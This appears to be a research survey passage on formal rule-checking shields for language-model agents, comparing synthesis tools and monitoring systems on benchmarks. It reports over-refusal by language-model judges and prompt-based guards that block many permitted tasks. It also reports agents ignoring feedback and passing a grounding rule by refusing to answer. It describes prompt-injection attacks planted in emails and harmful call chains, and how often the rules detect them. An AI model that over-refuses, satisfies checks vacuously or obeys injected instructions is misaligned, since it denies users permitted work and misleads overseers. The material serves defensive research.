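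A timeout, a crash or a lack of memory proves nothing about the rules. The builder can try another tool, limit the range of the numbers or write a stricter rule by hand and check it. For P5, one solver query is enough to check the formula for m. The solver looks for values that satisfy all of these conditions:

- s ≤ 2,000
- 0 < m ≤ 1,980 − s
- 0 ≤ f ≤ 20
- s + m + f > 2,000

No such values exist, so a permitted payment can never break P5. For a duty, the builder would also have to show that the agent makes progress, for example with a number that keeps falling.

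Sometimes a tool gives no answer because of how it represents the game. Suppose the agent can raise or lower a balance x by 1 any number of times. It must eventually hand the balance over while x is at least 0, and x must always stay below 10. After the handover, the environment, here a bank, can add any amount, so it wins by adding 10. But in the finite game, the environment must also announce correctly after every change whether x is below 0. This requires unlimited counting, so the environment has no finite strategy.

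Azzopardi, Di Stefano and Piterman (2026) solve this problem in *sweap* by also trying a version of the game in which the controller makes these announcements, so the bank can use its simple strategy. On a set of 95 problems, 23 of them unrealizable, this change let *sweap* solve 12 unrealizable problems that the older configuration could not.

### Results on benchmark problems

Issy and sweap are currently among the most capable tools for these games. Their developers have published several comparisons. The limits apply to each problem.

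| Comparison | Problems | Limits | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025 | 81 | 20 minutes, 16 GiB | sweap 61, next best tool 36 |
| Heim and Dimitrova, 2025 | 95 games, 102 temporal formulas, 56 in Issy's own format | 20 minutes, 4 GB | Issy 89, 73 and 42 |
| Heim and Dimitrova, 2026 | 239, of which 206 suited sweap | 20 minutes, 6 GB | new lemma method 195, standard Issy 191, sweap 20 |
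| Azzopardi and colleagues, 2026 | 266 | 10 minutes, 64 GiB | sweap 223, Issy 176 |

The first row counts problems for which a tool produced a strategy. The next best tool solved 54 if verdicts without a strategy are also counted. The second row counts only verdicts, using Issy's best single configuration for each set.

sweap's results in the last two rows differ enormously, and memory probably explains much of the difference. Azzopardi and colleagues state that the 2026 version needs at least 40 GiB by default, whereas Heim and Dimitrova gave every tool 6 GB. In their test, an earlier version of sweap timed out on 59 problems and failed on another 127 because of errors or lack of memory. They also translated the problems automatically and had to replace each unbounded input with a series of smaller steps, which they say can slow sweap down.

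The last comparison was harder for Issy in one respect, because it had to produce a program for each realizable problem. Issy did so for 126 of 200, and sweap for 165. In each comparison, the developers' own tool came first, so a builder should try both on the rules the shield will enforce.

Reasoning about loops helped both Issy and sweap solve more problems. In Heim and Dimitrova's 2026 test, Issy solved 113 problems without acceleration and 191 with it. In the 2025 test by Azzopardi and colleagues, sweap solved 31 problems without its initial facts about progress and 61 with them.

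Many of the problems are small. One describes an elevator with two locations and two integers, the current floor and the target, and sweap solved it in about 2.5 seconds. In a family of chained games, as the size parameter grew from 5 to 70, Issy's time rose from 4 seconds to 551 and sweap's from 6 to 46. Adding numbers that interact can increase the difficulty more than lengthening a chain. sweap solved a navigation problem with obstacles in about 5 seconds in one dimension and 11 seconds in two, but found no solution within ten minutes in six dimensions.

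Neither tool supports string arguments. Issy accepts Booleans, integers and real numbers, while sweap accepts only Booleans and integers. For a rule about file paths, a separate program has to test each path and pass the results to the tool as Boolean inputs. The builder must also add assumptions about which results can occur together. Otherwise, the tool may include a path that is under /hr/public/ but not under /hr/ in its analysis, and could report "unrealizable" because of a call that cannot exist.

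## What has been tested on language-model agents

The measurements so far come mostly from Java programs, recorded logs and synthesis benchmarks. Since December 2025, several research groups have also tested formal rule checkers on language-model agents. All of their systems can read a tool call's arguments and take earlier calls into account. Only MENTOR looks ahead by solving a game, and that game covers the choice of tool but not the argument values.

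### How the systems handle arguments

ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues, is closest to a symbolic automaton, since its finite automaton reads the truth values of fixed predicates. It also stores values outside the automaton. A context key holds a single fact, such as the caller's identity, and a counter holds a quantity, such as the number of transfers so far. One predicate tests whether an argument equals the value stored under a context key, so the key works like a register.

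One key is therefore enough for P3, but P2 would need a stored set of approved payees. The paper's refund example needs no such set, because it requires some approval before any refund and does not tie the approval to a particular customer.

ContrAgent stores values outside the automaton, which keeps the automaton finite but limits what ContrAgent can analyse in advance. When it checks rules for contradictions, it takes into account that "at most five calls" excludes "more than seven calls", but it treats such comparisons as true-or-false statements and does not model how a counter changes from one call to the next.

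*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, which translates rules into first-order logic. An SMT solver then checks whether the trace would still satisfy the rules if the proposed call were added. One rule allows an agent to open an order only after it has looked up the user by email, and only if that user owns the order. Like P2, this rule links two calls through a shared value. The number of remembered values has no fixed limit, because the solver works on the whole trace. A rule can also query the tools' current data, for instance to find an order's owner when no earlier call has returned it.

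Agent-C runs these checks while the model is still generating the call. With an open-weight model, it can regenerate a single argument. Providers of closed models do not reveal the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C resamples larger pieces with those models.

AgentLTL, a rule language from Elkoussy and Perez (2026), has quantifiers that range over values found in the trace. To check P2, a program would collect every payee who has received a payment, substitute each into "an approval of x came before the payment to x", and check the resulting formulas one by one. This resembles parametric slicing, and it avoids the infinite tables that MFOTL monitors have to rule out, because a trace contains only finitely many values. However, the number of formulas grows with the number of payees.

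FORGE, which Palumbo and colleagues presented in February 2026, evaluates policies over a graph of recorded events. The policies are written in Datalog, a database language whose rules derive new facts from stored ones. A rule can look up any number of earlier approvals, so P2 is easy to express. Xiao and colleagues point out that FORGE's policies have no temporal operators. A policy can require that something happened before a call, but it cannot require a later action, so FORGE cannot express the duty in P6.

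When these four systems block calls, they do so just before a violation would occur. Under P6, ContrAgent would therefore let an agent lock a record without a token unless someone had added a rule against it.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) can derive such a rule itself. It turns LTL rules into a finite game in which the agent chooses a tool and the environment chooses the result. In each position, it marks the tools that would make a violation unavoidable and the tools that bring the agent closer to fulfilling a duty. It tracks each record, customer or travel route separately, as in slicing. When comparing identifiers, it ignores capitalization and surrounding spaces, so "ACME" matches "acme" but not "Acme Ltd".

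MENTOR checks argument values outside the game, after the game has permitted the tool. It checks them against separate constraints, which can refer to earlier calls and their results. If the check fails, an SMT solver searches for permitted values. In the paper's main example, a travel agent may book business class only if the user has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. When the agent tries to book business class without such a reason, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the same flight in economy.

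This division of labour works for P1 but not for P5. Solving the game can show that paying is allowed, but it cannot derive the limit of 1,980 − s on the amount, so the rule's author would have to write that limit as an argument constraint. The tests described here did not use the methods that derive this limit automatically.

### Tests with live agents

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on three benchmarks that together cover eight domains. Claude Opus 5 translated each written manual into rules, and a smaller language model, the labeler, converted tasks and free-text results into structured events. MENTOR can enforce the rules by sending the agent a text that explains why a call was refused and suggests another, or by preventing an open-weight model from generating the tokens of a forbidden call.

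The table shows the share of single runs that passed the compliance test in four domains of the MANTRA benchmark, averaged over four open-weight models. AgentSpec, an earlier system, enforces explicit rules but does not suggest what to do next. In this comparison, its rules came from MENTOR's translation procedure.

| Domain | No shield | AgentSpec | MENTOR, text feedback | MENTOR, token control |
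|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 56% | 65% | 76% | 69% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 51% | 48% | 72% | 70% |
| Retail | 31% | 39% | 48% | 49% |
| Airline | 45% | 51% | 65% | 63% |

Text feedback raised the pass rate for every open-weight model in every domain. Commercial models gained less. GPT-5.4 mini's pass rate rose from 72% to 82% in Operations, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rose only from 76% to 78% there and stayed at 67% in Airline.

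The suggestions seem to explain much of MENTOR's advantage. On a task where the user asked for a business-class flight that the manual forbids, AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in five of those the agent never booked any flight. DynaGuard, which uses a language model to judge each call, refused 50 calls in a row in one run, including harmless lookups, because it misread the manual.

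An agent can ignore text feedback. In one case, Llama 3.1 kept trying to give a patient food without first checking the inventory, although MENTOR's feedback had identified the missing step. With token control, the model could not generate the forbidden call, and it completed the task.

The second benchmark, AgentOrca, covers bank and healthcare procedures. Anand and colleagues counted a task as passed only if all five runs succeeded. With text feedback, Llama 3.1's pass rate rose from 0% to 76% in the bank domain and from 0% to 85% in healthcare. Qwen3.6's rose from 82% to 90% in the bank domain and from 87% to 92% in healthcare.

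The scorer for the third benchmark, SOP-Bench, does not check tool arguments, so its scores are unreliable. In the patient-intake domain, 68% of the unshielded Qwen3 runs scored as successes registered a patient with details that did not match the agent's own lookups. With MENTOR's text feedback, no successful run had this fault. Qwen3's score rose from 29% to 61% in patient intake and from 46% to 63% in customer service, but Anand and colleagues left these scores out of their main results.

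On MANTRA, MENTOR lets an agent end a session with a duty unfulfilled once the agent has made 25 tool calls. The exact size of MENTOR's improvement is also uncertain, because the paper's tables give different figures for some unshielded baselines. On the stricter five-run measure, for example, unshielded Qwen3 passes 45% of Operations tasks in one table and 28% in another.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on all seven domains of the benchmark that Anand and colleagues call AgentOrca. The procedures permit the requested action in some tasks and forbid it in others. The agent's language model was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

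| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Both methods that relied on a language model to interpret the procedure refused many permitted tasks, and they refused more as the number of constraints grew. On permitted tasks with ten or more constraints, an agent with the procedure in its prompt completed only 18%, while ContrAgent completed all of them. With a weaker model, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 68% of the permitted ones, because a shield cannot give the agent skills it lacks.

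Elkoussy and Perez used artificial tools that perform simple arithmetic and have names such as tool_a, so the correct sequence of calls can be determined exactly. Real tools return less predictable results. They ran seven models under two kinds of enforcement. "Block and warn" refuses a violating call once but lets it through if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. "Soft block" keeps refusing and ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The scores are weighted averages of the rules each run satisfied, with 1 for full compliance.

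| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Compliance rose for five of the seven models under "block and warn" and fell slightly for two that had started with high scores. Answers became about two percentage points more accurate on average. Soft blocking lowered the score of three models, probably because ending a run also prevents the agent from completing the remaining steps. "Block and warn" cannot guarantee that a rule holds, because a blocked call goes through if the agent repeats it, but Elkoussy and Perez found that agents rarely did so.

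Agent-C has the highest reported compliance. Kamath and colleagues tested it on retail and airline tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. Open-weight models followed the rules for tool use in 38% of cases without protection, 74% with DynaGuard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C also raised compliance from 77% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 84% to 100% for GPT-5.

The 100% score is expected, since the program refuses every call its formal rules forbid. The share of tasks the agents completed within the rules is more informative. With forbidden calls blocked, it rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, so blocking did not reduce useful work in these tests.

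### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested MFOTL rules offline by converting recorded sessions into event logs and checking the logs with MonPoly. Most of the recordings came from two collections of attacks. In AgentDojo, an attacker places instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. In STAC, a series of calls that each look harmless leads to a harmful final call. A third collection, R-Judge, contains sessions that people have labelled as safe or unsafe.

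The study used five general rules. Each requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky call: destroying data, removing a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. The violation of the rule about money, for example, is:

financial(a) ∧ ¬F⁻¹ approved(a)

A rule "fires" when it reports a violation. The AgentDojo figures are for sessions in which the agent used GPT-4o.

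| Recordings | Number | At least one rule fired |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,931 | 1,354 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 123 | 36 (29.3%) |
| STAC, attack chains | 483 | 347 (71.8%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe sessions | 301 | 71 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe sessions | 270 | 44 (16.3%) |

With only 123 benign runs, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is 22.0% to 37.8%. Even 22% would be too high for a shield that blocks calls automatically, and Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the general rules only to select sessions for human review.

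MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu all reported violations in the same 347 STAC chains, so an error in evaluating the formulas is unlikely. But all three read the same event log, so if the conversion mislabelled a call, they would all give the same wrong verdict.

In practice, the general rules hardly depend on history. None of the AgentDojo recordings contains an approval, so the condition "no earlier approval" is true at every call. The formula above then reduces to financial(a), and a list of tool names would give the same verdicts. This explains the false alarms, since legitimate tasks also involve payments and emails. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the five rules fired on 97.4% of successful attacks but also on 79.2% of benign runs.

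The users never gave these approvals, so better parsing could not recover them. An AgentDojo user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. STAC allows several user messages, but only 3 of its 483 chains contain words of permission before the harmful call. For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recordings from τ-bench, where the agent must ask the user before changing any data, and found explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of them. But these recordings contain no labelled attacks, so they cannot show how many attacks an approval rule would catch.

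None of the three collections of safe and unsafe sessions records when calls happened, so a rule like P4 cannot be tested on them either. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own short logs for this test. MonPoly accepted an export made 12 hours after consent and reported a violation when the same export was made after 48 hours. This confirms that the formula works as intended, but not that such rules catch real attacks.

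Two more rules compare values in different calls, as P2 does. The first allows a payment only if earlier account data lists the payee as a sender or recipient. The second allows an email only if an earlier tool result lists the address as a contact. Kekatos and colleagues compared each rule with the general rule for the same kind of call.

| Tasks | Rule | Successful attacks detected | Benign runs flagged |
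|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking | payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Workspace | any export without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace | email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule removed almost half of the false alarms and missed somewhat more attacks. In one pair of banking runs, for example, the agent reads the inbox, retrieves past transactions and sends money. The legitimate payment goes to a supplier who appears in the transactions, while the attacker's account number appears only in an email. The tool names are identical, so only a rule that compares the payee with earlier data can distinguish the two runs.

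These percentages for GPT-4o are uncertain because they come from only 25 benign banking runs and 46 benign workspace runs. The reduction in false alarms is still well supported. Across all the models in AgentDojo, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms from 700 benign banking runs, and the recipient rule removed 37 from 1,376 workspace runs. Neither rule added any, because each fires only where the general rule would also fire.

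All of these results come from replayed recordings, not live shielding. A live agent might respond to a refusal by correcting its mistake, giving up or trying another route, which a recording cannot show. A false alarm in a recording also does not prove that the user's task would have failed. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call. Legitimate calls for the user's own task may have triggered some of these early warnings, since the general rules fire on such calls too.

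Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo recordings from 22 models. ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked 0.8% of useful runs. But the permitted recipients in its rules came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. A deployed shield would not have those solutions, so it would probably either miss more attacks or block more legitimate calls.

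The choice of rules can matter more than the engine that checks them. On the same 571 R-Judge sessions, ContrAgent detected 87.0% of the unsafe ones, while the five general MFOTL rules detected 23.6%. Xiao and colleagues derived ContrAgent's rules from R-Judge's list of risks, whereas Kekatos and colleagues used rules that were not specific to any benchmark. A company that writes rules for its own tools might do better than the general rules, but it is unlikely to match ContrAgent's figure on risks that nobody listed in advance.

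### Failures in recording and labelling

A proof about an automaton or formula assumes that the events given to the automaton or formula are correct. In the first version of the MFOTL study, a text pattern meant to recognise acknowledgements also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. Some read-only tools counted as approvals or financial actions. After correcting these errors, Kekatos and colleagues measured a detection rate of 70.1% on AgentDojo instead of 61.6%. The corrected patterns still classified only 47 of 54 tool names exactly as a person had. With other reasonable tool classifications, the share of benign runs flagged ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%.

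Using a language model to label events can introduce larger errors. Anand and colleagues varied MENTOR's labeler while keeping the rules the same. In the Sneaky Sasquatch domain, a Qwen3 agent passed all three of its runs on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 was the labeler. With five open-weight labelers, this fell to between 2% and 7%. With a small open-weight model that they trained on GPT-4.1's labels, it was 68%. In the Retail domain, the choice of labeler made little difference. A builder therefore has to test the labeler on the tools and texts that the shield will handle.

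Translating a manual into rules can fail in the same way. In the Operations domain, the Qwen3 agent passed all three runs on 64% of tasks with rules written by Claude Opus 5, but on only 34% with rules written by a Claude Sonnet model. MENTOR checks a translation against test traces that another language model wrote and labelled. Agreement on these traces supports the translation, but both models may make the same mistake in interpreting the manual.

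A rule can also hold because there was nothing to check. One of the AgentLTL rules requires every name, path or number in an agent's answer to appear in some tool result. An agent that refuses to answer mentions none, so it satisfies the rule automatically. When Elkoussy and Perez told agents to answer only from retrieved evidence, more answers satisfied the rule, but for the two larger models most of the increase came from incorrect answers, mainly refusals. Evaluations should therefore count cases with nothing to check separately from other satisfied rules.

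A rule cannot use an event that is missing from the log. Xiao and colleagues state that ContrAgent's counters depend on the surrounding software to report every event faithfully. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so a shield that reads only tool calls cannot stop them, whatever automaton it uses. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task, and others had it write the attacker's text in its reply.

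To make future recordings more useful, Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event, including the time, the recipient, the source of the information, an identifier for any approval, and the state of the system before and after the call. An approval field is useful only if the user has a chance to approve something, so the way the agent and user interact may also have to change. A rule that relies on earlier events can be trusted only as much as the sources of those events.
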